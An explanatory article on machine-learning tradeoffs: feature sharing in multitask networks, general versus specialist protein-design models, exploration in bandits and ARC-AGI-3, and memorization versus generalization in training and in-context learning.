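In *The Cost of Adaptivity*, Shihab and Habib (2026) explain part of this difference. Adapting can hurt performance very little when the unknown quantity only changes the scale of the problem. They tested an optimizer that didn't know how large its gradients (the slopes it follows to reduce error) would be. In a hard case, it lost 1.98 times as much as an optimizer tuned to the right scale, and this ratio was the same at every scale from 0.01 to 1,000. Adapting hurts performance more when two situations look alike in the data but require incompatible decisions. A router faces the same difficulty when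 two similar questions need different models. Exploration also provably requires a learner to give up some reward to find out which action is best.

### Learning quickly or doing two tasks at once

A network that learns several tasks can use the same internal features for all of them or develop separate features for each. Sharing speeds up learning, since practice on one task improves features that the others need. But tasks that share features interfere with each other when they run at the same time. Suppose one task is to name the left object's color, another is to name the right object's color, and the network represents color in only one place. It can name the colors one after the other, but it may mix them up if it tries to name both at once.

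Musslick, Cohen and colleagues had shown this conflict in shallow networks with simple tasks, and *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) also finds it in deep networks with more complex tasks. The conflict may also help explain why people have difficulty doing two things at once. Many psychologists attribute this difficulty to a central control mechanism. *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) discusses the alternative that tasks compete for the same representations, and asks why a brain would share representations if sharing has this drawback. A plausible answer is that sharing speeds up learning.

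Whether sharing features is worthwhile depends on how often the system will need both tasks together. If sharing saves 80 hours of training but adds one second to each such use, separate features save time overall only after 288,000 uses.

A system can learn to make this choice. In *Navigating the Trade-Off*, a meta-learning algorithm controls whether the network practices its tasks separately or together, which determines how much the tasks share. The algorithm isn't given the penalty for running the tasks one after another in advance. Its control over practice adjusts the tradeoff to the environment, but not from moment to moment. Changing the network's features takes more training, so Kaura's idea of switching mental settings for an afternoon wouldn't work here.

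Unlike a brain, a digital network can also run two copies of itself, one for each task. It can then learn quickly from shared features and still do both tasks at once, but this takes about twice the computation.

### Do specialists have to win?

Goldfeder and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorem in predicting that a protein-folding specialist will beat an AI that also folds laundry. The theorem can't support this prediction, because both tasks have plenty of structure. Their argument from limited resources is better. They also have a good example in AlphaFold, which made large gains in predicting the shapes of proteins through training and design choices specific to that task. They accept that methods that make good use of more computing power tend to beat those based on human knowledge of a subject. Developers may therefore need to know less about proteins, but on this view their systems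 will still benefit from concentrating on proteins.

Recent results with general models test this directly. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on November 24, 2026, general-purpose models designed proteins using reasoning and ordinary code. The table combines results from a Japanese summary, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), and a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026).

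| Task | OpenAI's general model | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|
| Design a protein around a fixed part (computer test) | 43.7% (internal research model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Design a protein with a given overall fold (computer test) | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Fit a small molecule to a protein (computer test) | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Design a small protein that binds to a target (lab test) | 10.9% (GPT-6.2, with specialized tools) | 19% (RFdiffusion, in its original paper) |

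The computer tests refute the claim that specialists always win, though the margins are uncertain because the models may have memorized some of the test material. GPT-6.2 also scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the first task, where the internal model did well.

The lab test is less favorable to the general model. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins for five targets, then specialized models supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 proteins tested, 35 bound to their targets, 18 of them to a single target. RFdiffusion's higher rate comes from a different experiment, so the comparison is only rough. oaoage also reports that the general models were still weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, the task AlphaFold is best known for.

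Other recent work also combines general and specialized models. In August 2026, Anthropic reported results for 1,320 protein designs on 15 targets. It also tested whether specialized folding models could pick out promising designs. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026), Anthropic's general model, Claude, succeeded on 14 of the 15 targets.

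OpenAI also sells a specialist model, GPT-Rosalind, for life sciences research. heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind* reports that the model beat the general model GPT-5.4 on only six of eleven tasks in a test of research skills, but had the highest score of any available model on a separate bioinformatics test. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* describes an update that combines biological expertise with the coding and tool-use abilities of GPT-5.5, so even this specialist relies on general skills.

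The argument from scarcity requires comparing a generalist and a specialist with equal resources, which none of these comparisons does. A general model can beat a specialist simply because its developers spent far more on training it. A company that spent the same amount on a model for proteins alone might get better results. But it might also run short of useful protein data, while a general model can draw on what it learned about physics, chemistry and programming.

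## Can trained models decide when to explore and when to exploit?

Training can teach a model good rules for when to give up some reward to explore, and the best current models master unfamiliar games in fewer actions than a typical person. But no rule avoids losing some reward, and language models often stop exploring too soon or rely on a misleading clue.

### The multi-armed bandit

Researchers study the conflict between exploring and exploiting with the *multi-armed bandit*, the slot-machine problem mentioned earlier. The gambler has a limited number of plays, and each play earns a reward but gives information about only one machine. *Regret* is how much less the gambler earns than if they had always played the best machine. If machine A pays 0.6 on average and B pays 0.5, each play of B adds 0.1 to the expected regret.

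One simple rule plays a random machine 10% of the time and otherwise plays the one with the best average so far. It never stops exploring, so it keeps losing reward at the same rate even when the answer is obvious. The *upper confidence bound* (UCB) rule adapts instead. It gives each machine a score and plays the one with the highest:

score = average reward so far + *C* × √(ln *t* / *n*)

Here *t* is the total number of plays so far, *n* is the number of plays on this machine, and *C* sets how strongly the rule favors exploring. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the gambler learns more about the machine. The table uses *C* = 0.5.

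| Total plays | Machine | Plays | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | A | 15 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| 20 | B | 5 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| 100 | A | 75 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| 100 | B | 25 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.71 |

After 20 plays, B's larger bonus outweighs its lower average, so the gambler explores B. After 100 plays, the averages haven't changed but are based on more evidence, so the gambler exploits A. B's bonus grows slowly while the gambler plays A, and after about a dozen more plays, the gambler tries B again.

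The upper confidence bound (UCB) formula is written by hand, and it already adjusts the balance between exploring and exploiting as evidence arrives. To show that learned metareasoning adds something, a trained model has to beat both UCB and a fixed rate of exploration.

### The exploration that no rule can avoid

In 1985, the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved that any rule that does well on every bandit problem must keep returning to the worse machines. For two machines and a large number of plays *T*, its regret is at least about:

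(gap / *d*) × ln *T*

The gap is the difference between the two machines' averages, and *d* measures how easy it is to tell the worse machine's results from those of a machine as good as the best. If A wins 60% of the time and B wins 50%, *d* is about 0.02. Over 10,000 plays, even the best rule plays B about 450 times and gets about 45 fewer wins than always playing A would. If B wins only 20% of the time, the best rule plays it about 28 times and gets about 11 fewer wins. These figures are rough because the formula is exact only in the very long run.

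With a large enough *C*, UCB also keeps its regret to a multiple of ln *T*. In the long run, training can therefore reduce the multiple but can't stop regret from growing.

A gambler who expects machine A to be best could explore less, at the risk of losing more reward if another machine is better. In *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (2015), Tor Lattimore showed how large that loss can be. Regret against a machine is the reward lost compared with always playing that machine. If a rule guarantees a regret of at most *R* against one machine, its worst-case regret against some other machine is at least on the order of (plays × machines) / *R*. With two machines and 10,000 plays, and ignoring constant factors, a balanced rule has a worst-case regret of about 141 against each. Lowering the worst-case regret against A to 20 raises it to about 1,000 against B.

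Trained models face a strict tradeoff frontier between average reward and reward on unusual problems. A model trained on problems where option A is usually best can earn more on average by favoring A, but it loses far more when option B is best.

### When thinking uses resources too

These results don't account for the computation needed to choose a machine. *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning* (Godara and Alemán, 2024) adds it to the problem. The agent doesn't know the machines' payouts, and before each play it can give up a small amount of reward to look further ahead. The model extends the metalevel decision processes described earlier, in which the agent usually knows how its world works and only has to decide how long to plan.

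Thinking ahead can change whether an agent explores. Suppose machine A has won twice and lost once, machine B is untested, and 10 plays remain. If every win rate was equally likely at the start, A's expected rate is now 0.6 and B's is 0.5. An agent that doesn't look ahead plays A throughout and expects 6 wins. An agent that looks one step ahead sees that a win on B would raise B's expected rate to 0.667, and that after a loss it could return to A. Trying B once and then staying with the machine that has the higher expected rate gives 0.5 + 9 × (½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.6), or 6.2 wins.

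Looking ahead is therefore worth 0.2 wins. If calculating loses the agent more than that, it should play A without calculating. With fewer than four plays left, trying B lowers the agent's reward even if calculating loses it nothing.

Godara and Alemán proved that the best policy never runs a series of computations that leaves its next choice unchanged. They also proved that in this model further computation can raise the estimated value of an option but never lower it. The agent can therefore stop computing once the estimated value of its preferred option exceeds the highest value any other option could reach. These results make the problem much smaller, though still too large to solve exactly. The researchers allowed one computation per play, and got the same results when they allowed up to eight.

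As the penalty for computation rises, the simulated agents explore uncertain options less and repeat their choices more. Earlier experiments found the same two changes in people under time pressure or memory load. The match is only qualitative, because Godara and Alemán ran no new experiment on people. But if the model is right, greedy play (always choosing what looks best so far) can be good metareasoning when the penalty for thinking is high or few plays remain.

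### Networks that learn to explore

People designed the rules described so far. In 2016, Yan Duan, John Schulman and colleagues used a method called RL² to train a neural network to learn its own rule. They gave it thousands of bandit problems. At each play, the network received its previous action and reward, and it kept its internal activations (the temporary values it computes) until the problem ended. Training adjusted the network's weights to increase its total reward over each problem.

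The network's weights stayed fixed after training, so it stored what it learned about a new set of machines in its activations. In effect, it had learned a procedure for exploring. It came close to the best hand-designed algorithms on most bandit problems but fell behind on the largest ones. It caught up when the researchers trained it to copy the best algorithm, so the network could represent a better rule than the one it had found by trial and error.

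DeepMind's Agent57 (2020) learned to choose between whole policies while playing 57 Atari video games, some of which give almost no reward until the player has done many things right. It trained a family of 32 policies, from highly exploratory ones to ones trained only to score points. A selector chose one policy for each episode, using a version of UCB that counted only recent results. The selector could therefore favor exploratory policies early in training and others later, and settle on a different mix for each game. Agent57 was the first system to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games, but it needed tens of billions of frames of play. It is only partly an example of learned metareasoning because the selector's rule was hand-written.

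### Training language models on bandits

Early language models explored poorly unless told to explore. Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two early Gemini models. When the prompt asked only for the highest total reward, the models often settled early on a worse slot machine. They did better when the prompt told them to find out which machine was best. With that instruction, GPT-4 was competitive with UCB when the best machine won at least 40 percentage points more often than the other, but struggled when the difference was 20 points. In a small grid with a hidden reward, the models often went back to squares they had already searched.

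Training improves on this. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen 2.5 language models on bandits with five machines and 50 plays. They compared four kinds of training. In one, the model imitated worked examples of the UCB calculation. In the other three, it learned by trial and error, with rewards based on the machine's payout, the true quality of the machine it chose, or whether it chose the same machine UCB would have.

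They then tested each model on 64 new problems of 300 plays each. The table gives results for the larger, 7-billion-parameter model. A problem counts as abandoned if the policy never chose the best machine from play 150 onward.

| Policy | Average reward after 50 plays | Average reward after 300 plays | Best machine chosen | Problems abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always greedy | 0.91 | 1.01 | 71.7% | 16 of 64 |
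| UCB | 0.91 | 1.04 | 80.6% | 3 of 64 |
| Qwen before training | 0.55 | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0 of 64 |
| Imitated UCB calculations | 0.92 | 1.05 | 81.3% | 4 of 64 |
| Learned from payouts | 0.81 | 1.01 | 79.8% | 3 of 64 |
| Learned from true quality | 0.84 | 1.01 | 81.1% | 4 of 64 |
| Learned to match UCB's choices | 0.92 | 1.05 | 85.7% | 6 of 64 |

All four kinds of training helped a great deal, and part of the gain came from greedier play. The model chose the machine with the best average so far on 65% of plays before training and on 92% to 97% afterwards. The model that learned to match UCB's choices slightly outscored UCB, but it abandoned the best machine on six problems, compared with three for UCB. Those counts are weak evidence of a difference, but the untrained model never abandoned the best machine.

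The trained model's written reasoning helps explain the failures. In 98% of cases it used a formula like UCB's, except that a machine's bonus depended only on how many times that machine had been played. Under UCB, the bonus of a neglected machine keeps growing. If B wins once in five plays while A keeps averaging 0.6, UCB with a *C* of 0.5 tries B again after about 140 total plays. Under the learned formula, B's score stays at 0.50, so the gambler never returns to it. A machine with a true win rate of 70% starts this badly in about 3% of cases.

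Chen and colleagues suggest that rewarding the model for matching UCB encouraged it to play greedily. Once UCB has enough evidence, it plays greedily most of the time, so a model can match most of UCB's choices by being greedy. The short training problems probably contributed too. After 50 plays, the purely greedy rule had earned as much as UCB, so the model had little to gain from more patient exploration. It may have learned a rule that works well for 50 plays and then used it on problems with 300 plays.

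These results offer limited support for learned metareasoning. The two best models had UCB as a teacher. The model that learned only from payouts was worse than the greedy rule after 50 plays and no better after 300, and a smaller model with 3 billion parameters struggled to learn at all without a teacher. In RL², too, copying a good algorithm worked better than discovering one.

A model trained to imitate the UCB calculation using only rewards of 0 and 1 made systematic arithmetic errors when given negative rewards, and its choices then often didn't follow from its calculations. The version trained by trial and error to match UCB's choices was more robust.

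### When names mislead

Unlike UCB, a language model also reads the names of its options. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested how much these names matter by giving three models a choice of three options whose rewards averaged 75, 50 and 25 points. In one scenario, the options were clothes to recommend to a user. The names were random strings such as "f4tjo5", ranks ("Highest", "Intermediate", "Lowest"), or descriptions whose value the model could infer from general knowledge and the user's details. In the misleading version, the researchers swapped the names of the best and worst options.

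The table gives regret in the clothing scenario as a share of the maximum possible. An agent that always chose the worst option would score 1. Payouts had no random variation, so trying each option once was enough to find the best.

| Policy | Random names | Helpful ranks | Misleading ranks | Helpful descriptions | Misleading descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
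| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| UCB (ignores names) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The models could skip exploring and beat UCB when the names were helpful, but when the names were misleading, Qwen and OLMo kept choosing a bad option even though two more tries would have revealed a better one. This resembles Lattimore's frontier, since betting on one option lowers regret if the bet is right and raises it if the bet is wrong. Based on these figures, Qwen's trust in ranks beats UCB on average only if the ranks are right more than 84% of the time. Real labels may well be that reliable, so using them isn't foolish, but it is a mistake not to check them when a check takes only two turns.

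The sign of the reward also affected whether models explored. When the researchers forced a model to start with the option it favored and varied the reward from −2 to 2, Qwen and OLMo became much more likely to switch once the reward fell below zero. Subtracting the same amount from every reward does not change UCB's choices. The language models seemed to rely on an assumed scale of rewards and to treat any positive number as good enough.

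Warning the models that names could mislead increased exploration slightly, and adding an instruction to explore increased it a lot. Both changes usually lowered regret when the names were misleading and raised it when they were helpful, so they changed the balance between exploring and exploiting without improving the tradeoff itself. Misleading ranks hurt Gemini much less than the other two models, but it still did badly with misleading descriptions. Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times, and all three models were much weaker than the best available in August 2026.

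### Is the conflict partly an artifact?

Some researchers question whether exploration and exploitation conflict at all in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model to reason using problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers often measure exploration in RLVR by how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. This spread tends to shrink as training makes the model more accurate, so the model seems to gain accuracy by exploring less.

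In *Beyond the Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off*, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that the conflict between exploration and exploitation may come from measuring them token by token. They instead used the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally as it writes. They measured exploration by how many independent directions a response's hidden states cover, and exploitation by how quickly that number grows as the response continues. The two measures were nearly unrelated. The researchers then designed a training method that rewards both, and reported gains of up to 21.4 percentage points on one set of exam questions.

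This is good evidence that a narrower spread over tokens needn't mean a narrower range of ideas, but it doesn't show that a model can explore without exploiting less. Two measures can be unrelated across many responses even if each response trades one off against the other, just as differences in overall ability between people can hide tradeoffs within each person. Hidden states that cover many directions also don't guarantee that the model tried a different way to solve the problem. And in a bandit problem, the conflict exists however it is measured, because each play can go to only one machine.

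### ARC-AGI-3

In a bandit problem, the player knows what the options are and what counts as a reward. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a set of simple video games on a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells, removes that help. The model can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. The instructions tell it that it is playing a game and should win, but not how the game works or what winning means. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine rules the player discovered earlier.

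The score for a level depends on how many actions the model needs compared with a typical person who completed it:

level score = (human actions / model actions)²

If a person needs 20 actions and the model needs 40, the model scores 25%. The ratio can't exceed 1.15, and later levels count for more. Every action the model takes to explore and learn the rules lowers its score, so blind trial and error scores almost nothing.

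When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 99.9%. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100% for GPT-6.2 and more than 97% for the best Google and Anthropic models.

The jump from 7.8% to 99.9% came from both a better model and better memory. A *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test, determines what the model can see of its own past. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and cut off the oldest moves in long games, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, the score on the easier public games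 rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two setups. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" keeps the model's hidden reasoning and summarizes long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
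| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The closest like-for-like comparison is therefore between 7.8% and 62.7%, both without retained reasoning. That is still a very large improvement, so *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) has a headline that is only partly right. The adapter lets the model keep what it has already worked out, as human players can, and contains no strategies for the games. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, told The Decoder that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue" but are acceptable if testers report the settings and costs clearly.

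With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected the score. Information from exploration is useful only if the model still has it when it acts. In these games, keeping that information mattered more than extra reasoning at each step.

ARC Prize also reports that Astra, with the adapter and maximum effort, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Astra wrote down the rules in a compact notation of its own and used them to plan. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people, even when they solved a game.

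This is strong evidence that a trained model can explore an unfamiliar environment efficiently, but three features of the test limit what it shows about the tradeoff. First, the score combines the actions used to explore with those used to carry out a plan. If a person used 15 actions to learn a level and 15 to finish it, and a model used 20 and 10, both would get the same score, although the model explored less efficiently and planned better.

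The games also have no randomness. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so one try can show what would take hundreds of plays to learn on a noisy slot machine. Lai and Robbins's limit comes from noise, so a perfect score here doesn't conflict with it. The score also doesn't show whether Astra would return to an option that had failed through bad luck, which is where the trained Qwen models went wrong.

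The score counts actions but not computation. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid human testers about $13 per game before bonuses. Astra needed less experience than people but far more money. Whether that is good metareasoning depends on the consequences of a wrong move, which are serious for a robot or a medical trial and negligible in a video game.

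It is also uncertain how far the skill carries over to other settings. The foundation kept the test games private and made them unlike the public ones, but warns in its paper that developers could train models on large numbers of similar games. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the result impressive and the robustness of the ability "THE key question".

A model may not need a separate exploration policy to do well on these games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56% on a public competition leaderboard with one graphics processor and nine hours of running time. It uses an open-source language model and has no learned exploration policy. The agent tests its guesses with short batches of actions and records confirmed rules and rejected ideas in files for later use. But one submitted version used weights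 trained by reinforcement learning, which could have taught it exploration habits indirectly.

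## Is the balance between memorizing and generalizing fixed by training?

A learner can memorize the new examples it gets from exploring, or it can generalize from them by finding a pattern that also covers cases it hasn't seen. Training largely determines which a network does, and further training can shift the balance in either direction. A finished model can still rely on stored knowledge for some inputs and on the text it is given for others. This switching is mostly a learned response to the input rather than metareasoning, but deciding whether to run a search is metareasoning.

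### Why good generalization can require memorizing

Memorizing and generalizing sound like opposites, but Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined memorization in a way that allows both at once:

memorization of an example = chance of labeling it correctly after training with it − chance of labeling it correctly after training without it

Suppose a network labels a photo of a rare bird correctly 95% of the time if the photo was in its training data, and 10% of the time if it wasn't. The photo's score is the difference, 0.85, which means the network has memorized its label. A photo of a common bird might score close to 0, because the network can learn the label from other photos of the same species. On average, this score equals the gap between a network's accuracy on its training data and its accuracy on new data.

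Feldman proved that memorizing can be necessary when many kinds of example are rare. In a training set of *n* examples, some kinds appear exactly once. Some of these are oddities that will hardly ever appear again, while others make up about one in *n* future cases. A single example doesn't reveal which it is, so a learner that ignores one-off examples to avoid the oddities also loses the useful ones:

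expected error ≥ lowest possible error + *τ* × expected number of one-off examples the learner gets wrong

Here *τ* is the average frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once. Feldman gives an example with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, where the second most common kind is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. About 17% of the training examples are the only ones of their kind, and *τ* is about 0.47/50,000. If there are ten equally common labels, a learner that guesses the labels of these examples gets nine in ten wrong. This raises its error about 7 percentage points above the lowest possible, which is about 15%.

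The theorem assumes that the learner can't work out a rare example's label from the other examples. If it can, it doesn't need to memorize the label, and memorizing a wrong label can do harm when there are many correct examples of the same kind. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) also notes it is unclear how far theoretical settings like this carry over to typical datasets.

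Some practical evidence does come from privacy-preserving training, which limits how much any single example can affect a model and so prevents it from memorizing individual labels. Feldman cites a test in which such training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits, and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photos of house numbers. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized examples may also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

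### Grokking

The balance can also change during training. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on division modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96. The network trained on half of the possible equations, with every number shown as an unrelated symbol, and had to fill in the other half. It fitted nearly all the training equations within 1,000 steps but showed very little sign of generalizing until 100,000, so for a long time it seemed to have only memorized them. It took close to a million steps to do as well on the unseen equations.

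With less data, the network took much longer to generalize. In a similar task, when the network trained on 25% to 30% of the equations, removing another 1% of the data raised the typical time to generalize by 40% to 50%. Weight decay, which shrinks weights toward zero, more than halved the number of examples the network needed to generalize compared with most other changes. For one complicated formula, the network memorized the training equations but did not generalize in the time allowed, even when it trained on 95% of the equations.

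Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic and outside neural networks. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it with images, language and molecules, and found ways to eliminate it on arithmetic-like tasks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in several other statistical models, including linear regression. They suggest that it may occur wherever complexity and error guide the search for a solution.

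### A memorizing predictor and a generalizing one

A network can also learn a task after training from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This is called *in-context learning*. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) asked why some networks do this by recalling tasks from training, while others learn a method that also works on new tasks.

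One of their experiments uses urns of colored balls. The researchers first create a set of training urns, each with its own random mix of colors. They then repeatedly draw a sequence of balls from one urn, and the network has to predict each next ball. It could use either of two strategies:

- The *memorizing predictor* stores the mix in every training urn. It uses the balls drawn so far to judge which of those urns they came from, and predicts from the stored mixes.
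- The *generalizing predictor* ignores the training urns and estimates the mix from the balls drawn so far.

Both strategies use the context, but only the first depends on having seen the urn in training. Suppose there are two training urns containing only red and blue balls, one 80% red and the other 20% red.

| Urn | Balls so far | True chance of red | Memorizing predictor | Generalizing predictor |
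|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training urn | 3 red, 1 blue | 80% | 76% | 67% |
| New urn | 60 red, 40 blue | 60% | 80% | 60% |

The memorizing predictor needs fewer balls to predict well for a familiar urn. But it treats the new urn as the 80% one, and more balls only increase its confidence in this error.

Wurgaft and colleagues also tested networks on predicting numbers from a weighted sum of inputs and on classifying items. In all three settings, the networks behaved mostly like one predictor or the other. They memorized when there were few training tasks and generalized when there were many. With an intermediate number, they generalized first and memorized later, the reverse of grokking.

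### How training weighs fit against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues explain these changes by two opposing pressures. Memorizing predicts the training data better, and the evidence for this builds up as training goes on. But memorizing is also more complex, since the network has to store every task, and networks favor simple solutions. Their model treats the network's output as a weighted average:

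prediction = *p* × memorizing prediction + (1 − *p*) × generalizing prediction

The weight *p* comes from the log odds of memorizing, which are 0 when the two predictors have equal weight:

log odds = *γ* × *N*^(1 − *α*) × advantage of memorizing − complexity penalty

*N* is the number of training steps, and the advantage is how much better memorizing predicts the training tasks. To set the penalty, the researchers wrote a program for each predictor, compressed it together with its data, and measured the size of the resulting file. They raised each size to a power, *β*, and took the difference.

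For example, suppose *α* is 0.5, *γ* times the advantage is 0.1, and the penalty is 10. After 2,500 steps, the log odds are 0.1 × 50 − 10, or −5, so the memorizing predictor has a weight of only 0.7%. Its weight reaches 50% after 10,000 steps and 99.3% after 22,500. Doubling the penalty to 20 quadruples the time it takes to reach 50%, to 40,000 steps. The penalty grows with the number of tasks to store, which helps explain why adding training tasks delays memorizing so much. If there are so many tasks that the two predictors give almost the same answers, memorizing has almost no advantage and may never take over.

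The model fits the networks very well. It has only three fitted numbers in each setting, *α*, *β* and *γ*, and it also predicted the networks' behavior in conditions not used for fitting. In the weighted-sum task, it accounted for 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions. Its agreement with the networks averaged 0.92 in classification, and its rank correlation with them averaged 0.97 for the urns. On both measures, 1 would be a perfect match. Wider networks memorized more and had a smaller fitted complexity penalty.

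However, these were small networks on tasks with only two plausible strategies, and a language model trained on ordinary text may have many more. A program's compressed size is also only a rough guide to how hard it is for a network to implement.

The word "rationally" in the title describes the outcome of training and doesn't mean the network reasons about which strategy to use. The weight *p* depends on the training steps and the training tasks but not on the prompt. An ideal predictor like the one in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) would also adjust its weights to the evidence in each prompt. If every mix is equally likely in a new urn, the 100 balls in the table are over 8,000 times more likely to come from a new urn than from a training urn. A good selector would therefore rely almost entirely on the generalizing predictor for this prompt.

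Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their model only to sequences from training tasks, so the fit doesn't show whether a network changes its weighting when a task is unfamiliar. But once the networks had memorized the training tasks, they did worse on new ones. A network that chose the right strategy for each prompt would have kept doing well on both kinds of task.

### Different circuits for different strategies

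Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced such strategies to separate circuits inside a network. They used Markov chains, which are sequences where the chance of each next symbol depends only on the current one, much as tomorrow's weather might depend only on today's. They trained a two-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network behind most language models, on sequences from a fixed set of chains with ten symbols each. It used up to four strategies:

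- *Symbol counts:* it predicts from how common each symbol has been in the sequence.
- *Pair counts:* it predicts from which symbols have followed the current one.
- *Recognition from symbols:* it uses symbol counts to judge which training chain it is seeing, then predicts from what it has stored about that chain.
- *Recognition from pairs:* it does the same using pairs of neighboring symbols.

The first two strategies generalize to new chains, while the last two rely on memory. The number of training chains determined which strategies appeared and in what order.

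| Training chains | Order of strategies |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Symbol counts, recognition from symbols, recognition from pairs |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Symbol counts, pair counts, recognition from pairs |
| More than about 7,000 | Symbol counts, pair counts |

The network uses an *induction head* for pair counts. One layer records, for each symbol, which symbol came before it. The next layer finds earlier places where the current symbol appeared and reads what came after. For recognition from pairs, the network averages information about all the pairs into a "task vector", a list of numbers that identifies the chain. When the researchers moved this vector from a sequence generated by one chain into a sequence generated by another, the network predicted as if the second sequence came from the first chain.

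The lower threshold depends on whether the network memorizes the chains before it forms an induction head. Memorizing takes longer with more chains, but the induction head forms at about the same time regardless of their number. The threshold roughly doubled when the researchers slowed the induction head's development, and rose tenfold when they sped up memorizing by giving the network the identity of each chain. Close to the threshold, the outcome depends on the random seed. Of 64 networks trained on 94 chains and differing only in their seeds, some formed an induction head early and others still had none after 50,000 steps.

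The upper threshold seems to be a limit on how many chains the network can store and retrieve. Its exact value is uncertain because Gibson and colleagues estimated it by extrapolation, and a second method gave about 5,000.

### In-context learning can fade

The switch from generalizing to memorizing matters in practice because developers may not notice it. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed a network eight handwritten characters with labels, then asked it to label a ninth. Each character had the same label throughout training, and the context always included examples of the character to be labeled, so the network could either copy the label from the context or remember it. To test copying alone, the researchers gave the characters new random labels in each sequence. The network learned to copy, then gradually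 lost this ability over very long training, even though its training error kept falling.

Copying lasted longer when there were more kinds of character, when some kinds were moderately more common than others, and when the network was wider. L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights, preserved copying most reliably. With the right penalty, copying lasted as long as the researchers trained the network, but the network then stored few or no labels in its weights. The penalty therefore moves the network to a different point on the same tradeoff frontier. However, penalizing the attention weights used for copying can make in-context learning fade in the simplified network described in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024).

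Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller version of the experiment in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They found that the network eventually replaced copying with a hybrid strategy rather than pure memory. It memorized each character's label but could use it only if that label also appeared somewhere in the context. Copying and the hybrid strategy compete for the network's first layer but share its second. They also help each other, since the network struggled to learn copying when copying was the only strategy that worked.

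This suggested a way to preserve copying. The context normally contains a different drawing of the character in question, which makes matching harder. When the researchers included the identical drawing, matching became easier and copying persisted.

Changing how a network gets its depth also helps. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared a standard 12-layer network with two others. The "grown" network starts with four layers and duplicates some of them during training, while the "looped" network runs the same four layers three times. On the handwriting task, both kept more of their ability to copy than the standard one but remembered fewer labels. The grown network did about as well at both copying and remembering as a plain four-layer network, so starting small may explain much of its result.

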